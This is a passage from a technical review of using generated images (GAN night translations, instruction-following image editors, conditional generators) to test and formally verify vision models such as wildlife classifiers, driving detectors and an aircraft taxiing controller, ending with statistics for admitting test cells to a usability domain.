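Hashemi and colleagues trained their translators on the training parts of the two collections, which the evaluator in their scenario wouldn't have. This could also favour a model trained on the same night photographs, because the generated night images would resemble its training data. They also tried a large general image editor with hand-written prompts, but found its images unreliable for testing.

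CycleGAN-Turbo has trouble removing daytime shadows from images it converts to night, because it has to restore them when it converts the images back to day. *CycleVAR* (2025), which introduces a competing model, reports that CycleGAN-Turbo changes the overall colour but doesn't produce convincing night lighting or reflections.

### The admission rule

Before adding the generated images, the program compares their features with those of the real night images, using three measures:

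- *Drift* is the difference between the features of two groups of images. A low value means that the groups are similar.
- *Coverage* is the distance from an image to its 20th nearest neighbour in the feature space. A small radius means that the test set has many similar images. The number 20 is the default in DataEval, the toolkit that Kitware used, and comes from a 1976 book on sampling.
- *Completeness* is the share of the feature space that the test set reaches. The program divides the space into boxes and counts those with at least one image.

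The program accepts the batch if the generated images have lower drift and a smaller radius than the day photographs, and if they raise the completeness of the whole set.

| Added to the 100 real night images | Wildlife: drift | Wildlife: radius | Driving: drift | Driving: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 3.465 | – | 0.334 |
| Day photographs | 0.290 | 3.342 | 0.514 | 0.334 |
| Generated night images | 0.104 | 3.115 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

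Both batches passed. Adding them to the day and night photographs raised completeness from 0.259 to 0.392 for the wildlife cameras and from 0.582 to 0.702 for the cars.

Each of these measures would be easy to satisfy alone. Adding twenty copies of every night photograph would shrink the radius to zero, but the rule would reject the copies because they would fill no new boxes. Pictures of static could fill empty boxes, but they would probably increase the drift, so the rule would reject them too. The rule's main weakness is its comparison with day photographs, because a poor imitation of night can still be closer to real night photographs than a photograph taken at noon is.

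The completeness score also depends on the version of the toolkit. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* now defines it by the number of directions in which the features vary. If they vary equally along 64 of 512 directions and not at all along the others, completeness is 64/512, or 0.125. According to the same page, these scores reflect the network rather than the images when the features are poor.

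### Choosing between two models

For each collection, Hashemi and colleagues trained one model on real day photographs and another on real day and night photographs. The second model should score higher on a good test set.

They scored the wildlife classifiers by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of positive cases found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

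The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.04 has an F1 of only 0.08. The detectors were scored by mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over different levels of recall and then over the object classes.

| Test set | Wildlife: day-only model | Wildlife: day-and-night model | Driving: day-only model | Driving: day-and-night model |
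|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with little night | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| With generated night images | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.403 | 0.417 |
| With more real night images | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.427 | 0.443 |

On the original test sets, the worse model scored slightly higher for both wildlife and driving. With generated images added, the better model led by 0.051 for wildlife and 0.014 for driving, compared with 0.042 and 0.016 with real images. The scores with generated images were within 0.012 of those with real images for wildlife, but about 0.025 too low for driving.

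With only two models, a random guess would pick the right one half the time, so the closeness of the scores is better evidence than the correct choice of model. Hashemi and colleagues call the margins significant but give no confidence intervals, and a lead of 0.014 in mAP is small.

An evaluator could also have found the better wildlife model without generating any images. On real night images alone, the day-only classifier had an F1 of 0.073 and the other classifier had 0.445. Scoring the 100 night images separately would almost certainly have shown this difference, and counting each of them three times would have given roughly the same mix of day and night as the full set. Hashemi and colleagues don't compare their method with either approach. Generated images would be more useful to an evaluator with 15 night photographs, but they didn't test the method with so few.

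### The wrong kind of night

As a further check, the researchers swapped the translators. The one trained on wildlife photographs made the driving scenes look infrared, and the one trained on driving photographs darkened the wildlife scenes but kept them in colour. The table gives the models' scores on night images alone.

| Night images | Day-only model | Day-and-night model | Admitted by the rule? |
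|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, real | 0.073 | 0.445 | – |
| Wildlife, right translator | 0.100 | 0.452 | Yes |
| Wildlife, wrong translator | 0.282 | 0.341 | No |
| Driving, real | 0.354 | 0.411 | – |
| Driving, right translator | 0.372 | 0.411 | Yes |
| Driving, wrong translator | 0.366 | 0.409 | No |

For wildlife, the rule only narrowly rejected images that would have given very misleading scores. These images had lower drift than the day photographs and failed only because their radius was 3.343 instead of 3.342.

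For driving, the wrong images had a much higher drift than the day photographs, but they predicted the detectors' scores as well as the right ones did. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that features of the whole image don't capture the fine detail that matters for detection. But the good match for driving may also be weak evidence that the generated night images are accurate, as with the frost filter that predicted scores in fog.

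### An average that matched by accident

The overall mAP on GAN images can also agree with the mAP on real images while the scores for individual classes are badly wrong. This happened in a 2021 experiment that Xu, Souly and Brahma described in *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*. They trained the detector YOLOv5 on daytime photographs of highways, then tested it on 149 real night photographs and on 149 day photographs that CycleGAN had altered to look like night.

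| Class | Objects in real night images | Objects in GAN images | Score on real night images | Score on GAN images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,055 | 996 | 0.189 | 0.392 |
| Trucks and buses | 227 | 180 | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Motorbikes | 12 | 21 | 0.294 | 0.119 |
| Average of the classes | – | – | 0.205 | 0.188 |

The averages are close only because the errors cancel out. The GAN images made the detector look twice as good as it was at finding cars, and less than half as good at finding trucks, buses and motorbikes. Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the scenes, since the real night photographs had about twice as many cars. The motorbike row is unreliable because there were so few motorbikes. Xu and colleagues called the results inconclusive on whether GAN images alone can validate a detector.

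Hashemi and colleagues report only the overall mAP for their driving images, so their close match could hide the same problem. An evaluator should compare the scores class by class on whatever real images are available.

Xu and colleagues found one failure in both the real and the GAN-generated images. The detector sometimes marked the lower half of a truck as a car, probably because the headlights lit only that part. The GAN images were therefore useful for finding a real failure, even though they were a poor guide to how often the detector would miss a truck.

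### Rain and snow

In an appendix, Hashemi and colleagues apply the procedure to rain and snow in the driving photographs, with less success. The program found 72% of the rainy images, and 78% of its "rainy" labels were correct. For snow, it used the labels "summer" and "winter" as a substitute and scored 79% on both measures. Rain ranked first in cluster recall and winter only third, at just under 50%, so an evaluator following this ranking would have filled the wrong gap.

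A general network's features hardly distinguished the weather, so the researchers used a network trained to recognise it. The generated images easily passed the check based on this network's features. Their drift was 0.062 for rain and 0.036 for snow, down from 0.400 and 0.246 for clear photographs. But to a person, the images had barely changed. Most had a darker sky and a duller tone but lacked the wet roads or bare trees of the real photographs.

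Hashemi and colleagues find it encouraging that the network responded to such subtle changes. But this response may equally mean that the translator learned the tint the weather network relies on. In Tijink and colleagues' tests, reflections on wet ground did the most harm, so a model could do well on these darkened streets and fail in real rain. The appendix gives no detector scores for rain or snow that would settle this.

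### Asking a jury of models

Hashemi and colleagues deliberately didn't judge how realistic the images looked. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues at the London company Advai judged the realism of edits that add fog, rain, snow or night to 40 clear-day street photographs. They compared two libraries of filters with four image editors that follow written instructions.

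A jury of three vision-language models checked the edited images. Each model compared the edited image with the original and accepted the edit only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The jury also checked real photographs, and accepted all of those taken at night and 99% of those in fog, but only 93% in rain and 92% in snow.

The last column below is calculated from the reported reasons for rejection, as a share of all judgments.

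| Method | Type | Accepted | Rejected at least partly because the scene had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | Editor | 95% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Editor | 90% | 4% |
| GPT-Image-1 | Editor | 86% | 11% |
| Flux Kontext | Editor | 63% | 8% |
| imgaug | Filters | 26% | 1% |
| albumentations | Filters | 24% | 13% |

The snow filter in albumentations washed out some images until objects were hard to see. This contradicts the claim by Ruck and colleagues that filters preserve the scene perfectly and fail only by looking artificial, though the claim is nearly true of imgaug.

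The reasons for rejection also varied with the condition:

| Condition | Only unrealistic | Only a changed scene | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| Rain | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Night | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Snow | 70% | 12% | 16% |

Nearly all rejections of fog edits were for poor realism, while snow and night edits were more often rejected for changing the scene as well. But filters account for over two thirds of all rejections, so these figures are a poor guide to the best editors. Qwen's fog received only three rejections in 120 judgments, all for changed scenes. In one image, a black car and a white van had disappeared.

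The acceptance rates depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99% of the real photographs but only 44% of the edited ones, while the other two judges accepted 72% and 76% of the edited ones. The four editors ranked in the same order with or without Gemini. Ruck and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to compare methods, not to certify images. People did not check the jury's decisions in a controlled study.

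The jury may also accept mainly images in which the weather is obvious. If it rejects real photographs of light rain, the test set it selects will contain mostly heavy rain, and the evaluator will learn little about how the model performs in light rain.

### When the features and the jury disagree

Ruck and colleagues also measured how close each edited image's features were to those of real photographs in the same condition. They subtracted the distance to bad-weather photographs in general:

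$$d_{\text{rel}} = d_k - d_0$$

With one feature, each distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose the feature is brightness, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 5 for night photographs, and an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 30 for all bad-weather photographs. An almost black image with a brightness of 10 scores 2 − 2.33 = −0.33. A street with bright lamps and a brightness of 45 scores 5 − 1.17 = 3.83. Because a lower score is better, the black image counts as the better picture of night, although it can't be used to test a car detector.

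Something similar happened with Flux, which made some night images almost completely black. These had distances between 92 and 142, while night images from Gemini and Qwen that all three judges accepted had distances between 337 and 406. Ruck and colleagues looked at such cases themselves and mostly agreed with the jury. Kitware's rule relies on features alone, so it could admit very dark images for the same reason.

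Drift is also measured over a whole batch, so it will barely change if 50 of 1,000 generated images have lost a car, even though the test set will then contain 50 wrong labels. An evaluator needs to check images individually, at least in a random sample. If people check 60 randomly chosen images and all still match their labels, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the batch are wrong. In such checks, *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* also records how often people are unsure whether the label still holds.

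An editor that follows written instructions can produce a picture of a condition that nobody has photographed, such as a particular tunnel under water. But an evaluator can't measure drift or $d_{\text{rel}}$ without real photographs of the condition. Only the jury or human reviewers can then check the picture, and they may never have seen such a tunnel.

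## Mapping the positions from which an aircraft can taxi safely

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that uses pictures from a camera on an aircraft's wing to keep the aircraft near the centre of a runway as it taxis. They used a GAN to prove a result for a whole range of images at once. Testers who count a model's errors on a batch of generated images can always miss a failure that lies between two of those images.

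The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. This is state estimation rather than object recognition or segmentation, but the method is relevant to image recognition because it produces an explicit map, in metres and degrees, of the conditions in which the controller works.

### Putting a generator in place of the camera

The controller turns the network's estimates of position, $\hat p$, and heading, $\hat\theta$, into a steering angle:

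$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

Distances are in metres and angles in degrees. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 4 m to one side of the centre and pointing 2° away from it, the steering angle is −3.84°, which turns the aircraft back towards the centre.

To prove that this keeps the aircraft on the runway, an engineer needs a mathematical description of every image the camera might take from each position. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out that nobody knows how to write one. Katz and colleagues instead used a conditional GAN trained on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. Its generator receives the position, the heading and two latent numbers, which account for other differences between images, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is.

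They then joined the generator to the control network. The result is one larger network that takes only four numbers as input and produces the camera image as an intermediate step.

A neural network *verifier* can calculate limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. Suppose one unit computes $2a - b$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 2 and $b$ between 1 and 3. The result must lie between −3 and 3. If the next unit replaces negative numbers with zero, its output must lie between 0 and 3. A verifier carries limits like these through every layer. The limits can be wider than necessary, because $a$ and $b$ may never take their extreme values together, but they always include every possible output.

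Several simplifications kept the calculation manageable:

- The controller reads grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, reduced from colour images of 200 by 360. This cuts each image from 216,000 numbers to 128.
- A network with about 232,000 parameters, trained to imitate the original GAN, replaced that GAN's 2.76 million.
- The two latent numbers stay between −0.8 and 0.8.
- A grid of 128 by 128 cells covers positions up to 11 m from the centreline and headings up to 30° either way.

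The proof can use small images because an aircraft could shrink its camera images in the same way before using them. But the proof applies only to this small controller, and a network that reads full-size images would need its own proof.

### One cell over one second

Each of the 16,384 cells is about 17 cm wide and half a degree high. For each one, the verifier finds the lowest and highest steering angle that the controller could choose, over every position and heading in the cell and every allowed pair of latent numbers. A program then calculates where the aircraft could go:

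$$p' = p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

The taxi speed $v$ is 5 m/s, the distance $L$ between the front and back wheels is 5 m, and the time step $\Delta t$ is 0.05 seconds. The change in heading is in radians. The controller chooses a new steering angle once a second, so the program applies these equations 20 times with each angle.

This example uses a real cell of the grid but invented limits on the steering angle.

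| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Position now | 4.125 m | 4.297 m |
| Heading now | 1.875° | 2.344° |
| Steering angle | −4.5° | −3.5° |
| Heading after one second | −2.63° | −1.16° |
| Position after one second | 4.10 m | 4.36 m |

The aircraft has turned back towards the centre but has hardly moved sideways. Its possible positions and headings overlap three columns and four rows of the grid, so the program records that this cell can lead to 12 others.

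When it has such a list for every cell, it can work backwards from the edge of the runway, 10 m from the centreline:

1. Mark every cell that is at least partly off the runway.
2. Mark every cell that can lead to a marked cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no new cells to mark.

The cells that remain unmarked are proved safe. The cell in the example is safe if all 12 of the cells it leads to remain unmarked. If any of them is marked, the example cell is marked too, although the aircraft might never reach that part of the grid. A marked cell therefore lacks a proof of safety, but an aircraft starting there wouldn't necessarily leave the runway.

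Katz and colleagues show the safe cells on a map but don't report what share of the grid is safe. Some cells would be unsafe with any camera. For example, an aircraft 9.9 m from the centreline and pointing outwards at 20° will leave the runway within a second, even if the network reads the image perfectly.

They also proved that the controller brings the aircraft towards the centre. Cai and colleagues repeated this analysis, starting with every position within 10 m of the centreline and every heading within 10°, which covers about 30% of the grid. After 22 seconds, the aircraft could be in only 661 cells near the centre, or 4% of the grid.

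### What the proof guarantees

The aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway if three conditions hold. It must start in a safe cell and move as the equations describe. At every control update, it must also receive an image that the generator can produce for its current position and heading, with both latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8. The latent numbers can change at every update, so the proof covers any sequence of such images, even one that changes abruptly from one update to the next.

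The equations assume a constant speed, leave out wind and skidding, and update the aircraft's position and heading in small steps. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) models the same taxiing system with position and heading changing continuously.

The condition on images is the hardest to check. The proof holds for a real camera only if the generator can produce every image the camera might take. If the training images all show a dry runway in daylight, the proof doesn't cover rain or dusk, and the map doesn't show this because its axes are only position and heading. The training images also came from a simulator, so the generator could match them perfectly and still miss details that a real camera records.

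A generator used for a proof needs different strengths from one used for ordinary tests. An unrealistic image can cause a false alarm when a tester samples images, but in a proof it only makes the controller's task harder. Some safe cells may then go unproved, but the proved ones remain safe. Missing images are far more dangerous in a proof. If mode collapse left the generator unable to show tyre marks, for example, the proof would be easier and the map would wrongly show some cells as safe.

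### Measuring what the generator covers

Katz and colleagues therefore proposed estimating how well the generator covers plausible images by measuring its *recall*, the share of real images that have a close match among the generated ones. Suppose a tester has 1,000 camera images with known positions and headings. For each one, the tester searches the allowed latent numbers for the most similar generated image. If 960 have a match within the chosen tolerance, recall is 96%, and the proof is not reliable for the other 40.

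Recall is a better measure for this purpose than FID, which mixes coverage with realism. But even a recall of 100% applies only to the images the tester collected. The matches are also approximate, and a network may react differently to two images that look nearly the same.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, include this difference in the proof. They assume that

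$$\sup_{s,\omega}\;\inf_{z}\;\|h(s,\omega) - g(s,z)\| \le \epsilon$$

Here $h(s,\omega)$ is the camera's image in state $s$ and surroundings $\omega$, and $g(s,z)$ is the generator's image with latent numbers $z$. The assumption is that every image the camera could take is within a distance $\epsilon$ of some generated image. The verifier then has to consider every image within $\epsilon$ of a generated one. If the assumption is true, a proof that covers all these images also holds for the camera.

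A larger $\epsilon$ makes the assumption easier to satisfy but the proof harder, because the controller has to handle more images. The assumption covers all possible surroundings, so no number of matching photographs can prove it, although a single photograph without a close match would disprove it.

To reduce computation, Ma and colleagues check only a sample of starting states and give a statistical bound for the rest, but they still cover all the latent numbers. They also make the controller easier to verify by taking one that already works and training it further, with a penalty on how fast the calculated limits spread over several steps. This training concentrates on the starting states that are hardest to prove safe.

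The method was tested on taxiing in X-Plane, on simulated cars and drones, and on a one-tenth-scale model car in a miniature city. For the model car, the generator was adapted with 400 photographs, each labelled by hand with the car's position and heading. A team that wants a proof for a real runway would need photographs labelled in the same way, taken in every condition the proof is supposed to cover.

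### Reducing the slack in the proof

Cai and colleagues addressed a different weakness of the 2021 method. Its limits are so wide that it fails to prove many safe cells safe.

Part of the slack arises within a single step. In the worked example, the highest final position combines the outermost starting position and heading with the weakest steering angle, −3.5°. This combination may be impossible, because an aircraft further out normally steers back more strongly. Cai and colleagues keep track of which steering angles go with which positions, which they call *composition*.

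The program adds more slack between steps by rounding up to whole cells. In the example, the aircraft's possible positions and headings fill only about 39% of the 12 cells they touch, but the next step starts from all 12 in full. *Unrolling* joins several copies of the generator, controller and equations into one large network, so that the program rounds up less often.

The table gives their results for taxiing. The first two columns of counts are for an aircraft that starts in a single cell.

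| Method | Cells after one step | Cells after two steps | Cells near the centre at the end | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 18 | 55 | 661 | – |
| Composition | 13 | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composition, two steps unrolled | – | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The final region shrank by 64%. The older method had already proved that the original aircraft converged towards the centre, so the reduction mattered only when Cai and colleagues made the problem harder. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, two-step unrolling proved that the aircraft stayed on the runway, while the 2021 method and composition alone both failed. For a controller with less training, composition alone was enough and the 2021 method failed. But the two-step analysis took about five and a half months on one machine, 77 times as long as the one-step analysis.

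### A car that takes longer to prove safe than to stop

Cai and colleagues also verified an emergency braking system, which must stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. The grid has 10,000 cells and covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the networks are of more modern types than the one used in the taxiing controller.

With one-step analysis and 20 braking commands a second, the program could not prove any cell safe, even for an almost stationary car nearly 60 m from the obstacle. At 0.3 m/s, a car moves 1.5 cm between commands, but each cell is 60 cm long. The program rounds this movement up to include the next cell, then repeats the process from there until the car appears able to reach the obstacle.

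Unrolling three steps helped, and so did giving fewer commands:

| Braking commands per second | Found unsafe by simulation | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

The slowest controller has the most cells proved safe, although it is the worst at braking, so a developer who chose by the size of the proved region would choose the wrong one. Undecided cells reflect the limits of the analysis, and developers have to count them separately from unsafe ones.

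The braking proof also covers very little variation in the images. The generator takes four latent numbers, which in training came from a standard normal distribution and so mostly lay between −2 and 2. The proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. The chance that four numbers drawn from that distribution all fall in this range is about four in a billion. For any given distance, the proof covers little more than one picture of the car ahead. Cai and colleagues state that safety with a GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, and this proof leaves out most of the images the GAN can generate.

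### Checking a guarantee in a new place

A generator that covers one runway well may not cover another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses what happens to a guarantee when the surroundings change. It measures, without a GAN, how often the estimator makes errors of each size in each part of the state space, and puts a confidence interval around each rate.

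Suppose an aircraft's network misjudges its position by more than a metre in 6 of 200 images taken about 4 m from the centreline. The true error rate might be anywhere between about 1% and 6%. A program called a model checker assumes the worst rates within all such ranges and calculates the lowest possible chance that the aircraft stays on the runway. If the network then makes the same error in 20 of 200 new images from another runway, its true error rate there is probably above 6%, so the developers can't rely on the original calculation.

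The final guarantee combines a minimum chance of safe operation with a degree of confidence that this minimum still applies in the new place. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a target despite errors in estimating the target's position. The confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four sets of runs without a change in conditions, and zero in ten sets with a large added bias.

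These cases were easy to tell apart because the smallest bias tested cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not be certain whether the original model still applied. A developer is more likely to miss a change that cuts success to 95%.

The confidence figures are also medians over all cells of the state space, so the model could be wrong in nearly half of the cells without lowering the median much. The formal guarantee is for the most conservative method, which uses the lowest confidence instead of the median. The difference matters for an aircraft because an estimation error is most likely to cause an accident in the few cells near the edge of the runway.

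The safety figures were cautious. In the unchanged conditions, the model checker guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs, although the agent always succeeded. In a second test, a simulated car had to climb a hill using noisy images. The method guaranteed success with a probability of 0.9991 from two starting states, but in both the car was already close to the goal and moving towards it at or near top speed.

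### Latent numbers with a physical meaning

A pilot cannot tell from a latent range of −0.8 to 0.8 when to trust the taxiing controller. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the GAN with a generator whose latent numbers are physical quantities, such as the lighting. They train it on simulated images with known positions and lighting, and penalize differences between each generated image and the original. If a proof covers lighting settings from 0.3 to 0.9, a developer can work out which real conditions that range includes and write a rule for using the controller.

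The position determines the layout of the scene. The latent numbers $z$ then adjust each channel $h$ of the almost finished image:

$$h' = (1+\gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z)$$

If a value in the channel is 0.5 and the lighting gives $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the new value is 0.7. The same two numbers apply across the whole channel, so better light can brighten the runway but can't move its edge. This keeps the image consistent with the aircraft's position. But the model therefore acts more like an adjustable filter than a generator that redraws the scene, so it would probably have trouble with a shadow that moves with the sun.

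Akinwande and colleagues compared their models with the earlier generators on images not used in training. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), which measures the difference between pixels, and the structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

| Task | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Original GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.041 | 0.855 |
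| Taxiing | Network that imitates the GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | New model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | New model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | New model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The two GAN rows for taxiing show that accuracy barely fell when a smaller imitation replaced the GAN in 2021. The new models do better on both measures, although their training objective included SSIM, which gives them an advantage on that measure. Neither measure is recall, so a model can score well by matching typical images closely and still be unable to produce the unusual ones that would invalidate a proof.

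The researchers also improved the verification program, which first simulates many runs from each cell to find failures. For the remaining cells, it calculates limits forwards in time, divides difficult cells into smaller pieces, and works backwards from the collision where that is easier.

On the grey braking system, with the same GAN that Cai and colleagues had used, this method settled all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464. Of the 3,868 cells that the earlier analysis had left undecided, all but one were safe. The work took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it on those 3,868 cells. For the colour system, the new model made it possible to prove 4,677 cells safe. Another 3,498 were unsafe, and most of the remaining 1,825 had not yet been analysed.

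Akinwande and colleagues had to change the controller to get the colour result. The original estimates distance with an attention network, a type that verifiers handle poorly, so they replaced it with a convolutional one. In trials of about ten hours per network, they could verify 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the original. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 38 cm compared with 17 cm for the original. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate controller and one that is easier to prove safe.

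Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to the camera model, that they trained and tested this model only on simulated images, and that no proof connects it to a real camera. They also did not repeat the taxiing proof with the camera model. A new taxiing map could include lighting limits alongside position and heading. Testers could then photograph a real runway at those limits to check whether the network's position estimates stay within the range the proof allows.

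## From test results to a stated range of conditions

Few recognition models are small enough for a proof over cells like the one for the taxiing aircraft. For the others, developers have to build a usability domain from test results, which they can do in five steps:

1. Choose conditions that people or instruments can measure.
2. Divide the conditions into cells.
3. Set the performance that the model must reach.
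4. Test the model in every cell.
5. Admit only the cells with enough evidence.

The example in this section is a hypothetical car detector for a vehicle that brakes automatically. The two conditions are the light level at the road surface, in lux, and the rainfall rate, in millimetres per hour.

### Conditions and cells

Conditions such as "night" and "bad weather" are too vague to check. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) suggest converting such categories into quantities, for example by replacing the time of day with ranges of light level. They developed their method to divide up an aircraft system's operational design domain (ODD), but most of the method also suits a usability domain.

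The other steps reduce the number of combinations. Engineers merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that merging hasn't hidden a difference that matters for safety. They then remove combinations that are physically impossible. They can also remove very unlikely ones if the certification authority agrees, but they keep any combination whose importance is uncertain.

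For the car detector, the developers choose four bands of light, from 0.1 lux (roughly a moonlit road) to 100,000 lux, and five bands of rain, from dry to 30 mm an hour, which gives a grid of 20 cells. Light or rain beyond the edges of the grid is outside the usability domain because nobody will test it. For each condition that isn't on the grid, the developers have to either fix it and state it as part of the domain, for example "clean lens, no fog, cars within 60 m", or let it vary in the tests as much as it will in use.

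Each extra condition multiplies the number of cells, so four bands of fog would turn 20 cells into 80. In a case study of a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, Stefani and colleagues divided relative altitude into 100 bands, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which already gives over six million combinations. Removing combinations that could not matter cut the number by about 60%.

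### How low the miss rate must be

The performance required of a model should depend on the harm its errors can do. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive the required performance from that harm for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

Pilots also watch for the signs, so safety engineers had rated a malfunction of the warning as minor, which allows one malfunction per 1,000 flight hours. They had then divided this allowance among the parts of the system, leaving the sign detector a maximum 2 in 10,000 chance of missing a sign during one taxi operation.

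The detector gets 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability $p$ and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

With $p = 0.1$, this comes to about 0.5 in 10,000, which is well within the target. The highest acceptable $p$ is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the detector to miss the sign in no more than 10% of images.

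This result depends mainly on the assumption that misses in successive images are independent. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next, because the camera has barely moved. In the extreme case, the detector misses the sign in either all 12 images or none, and a miss rate of 10% per image becomes a failure rate of 10% per approach, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent and says that engineers can use the formula to set the requirement but not to verify it. They also have to test whole approaches. To show a failure rate of 2 in 10,000, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, by the calculation in the next part.

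Suppose a similar analysis limits the car detector to missing at most 1% of cars. A detector that reports cars everywhere would meet this limit, so false alarms need their own limit and tests. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and warns that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

### 299 photographs without a miss

Suppose the detector's true miss rate in one cell is exactly 1%. The chance that it finds the car in one photograph is 0.99, and the chance that it finds the car in all of $n$ independent photographs is $0.99^n$. The developers want this chance to be at most 5%, so that a detector this bad would rarely pass:

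$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

Testers therefore need 299 photographs without a miss to say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%. A detector with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing this test.

The confidence applies to one cell. If the detector's miss rate were just over 1% in all 20 cells, it would have nearly a 5% chance of passing in each, and about a 64% chance of passing in at least one. Bonferroni's correction deals with this by dividing the allowed 5% among the cells. Each cell gets 0.25%, and the number of photographs per cell becomes

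$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.0025}{\ln 0.99} = 596.1$$

or 597. That is 11,940 photographs for the whole grid. In return, the developers can be 95% confident that every cell they admit meets the limit.

One miss changes the result considerably. If the detector misses one car in 299, the developers can only be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1.6%. To allow for one miss in a single cell, they need 473 photographs:

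$$0.99^n + n(0.01)(0.99)^{n-1} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 473$$

They also have to choose the rule before testing. Suppose they test 299 photographs, find one miss and then add 174 more in the hope of passing under the second rule. A detector with a miss rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

A rule that allows no misses also excludes good detectors. A detector that misses only 1 car in 1,000 has a 55% chance of processing 597 photographs without a miss, so on average it would fail in nine of the 20 cells. If the developers use 818 photographs per cell and allow one miss, they keep the same confidence and the detector's chance of passing in each cell rises to 80%.

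All these numbers hold only if the photographs are independent. At 30 frames a second, 299 frames of video last about ten seconds and may show only one car. The developers need 299 separate encounters with cars, on different streets and different days, in roughly the mix the vehicle will meet.

Pai arrives at a much larger number, 26,393 independent samples, because he solves a different problem. The sign detector is allowed to miss 10% of images, so a test without misses isn't a sensible requirement. Engineers have to estimate the miss rate to within 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution and is therefore cautious:

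$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is 0.012 and $\delta$ is the chance of a larger error, which he sets at 1 in 1,000. He notes that a normal approximation would give a smaller number. With a miss rate near 10%, it gives about 6,800.

### Which cells get in

The developers now photograph cars in all 20 cells. For each cell, the table shows how many of 597 cars the detector missed, except where the developers couldn't get enough photographs.

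| Light at the road | Dry | Up to 2.5 mm/h | 2.5–7.5 mm/h | 7.5–15 mm/h | 15–30 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–100,000 lux | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10–1,000 lux | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1–10 lux | 0 | 1 | 4 | 17 | 2 of 41 |
| 0.1–1 lux | 38 | 61 | 102 | 3 of 12 | No photographs |

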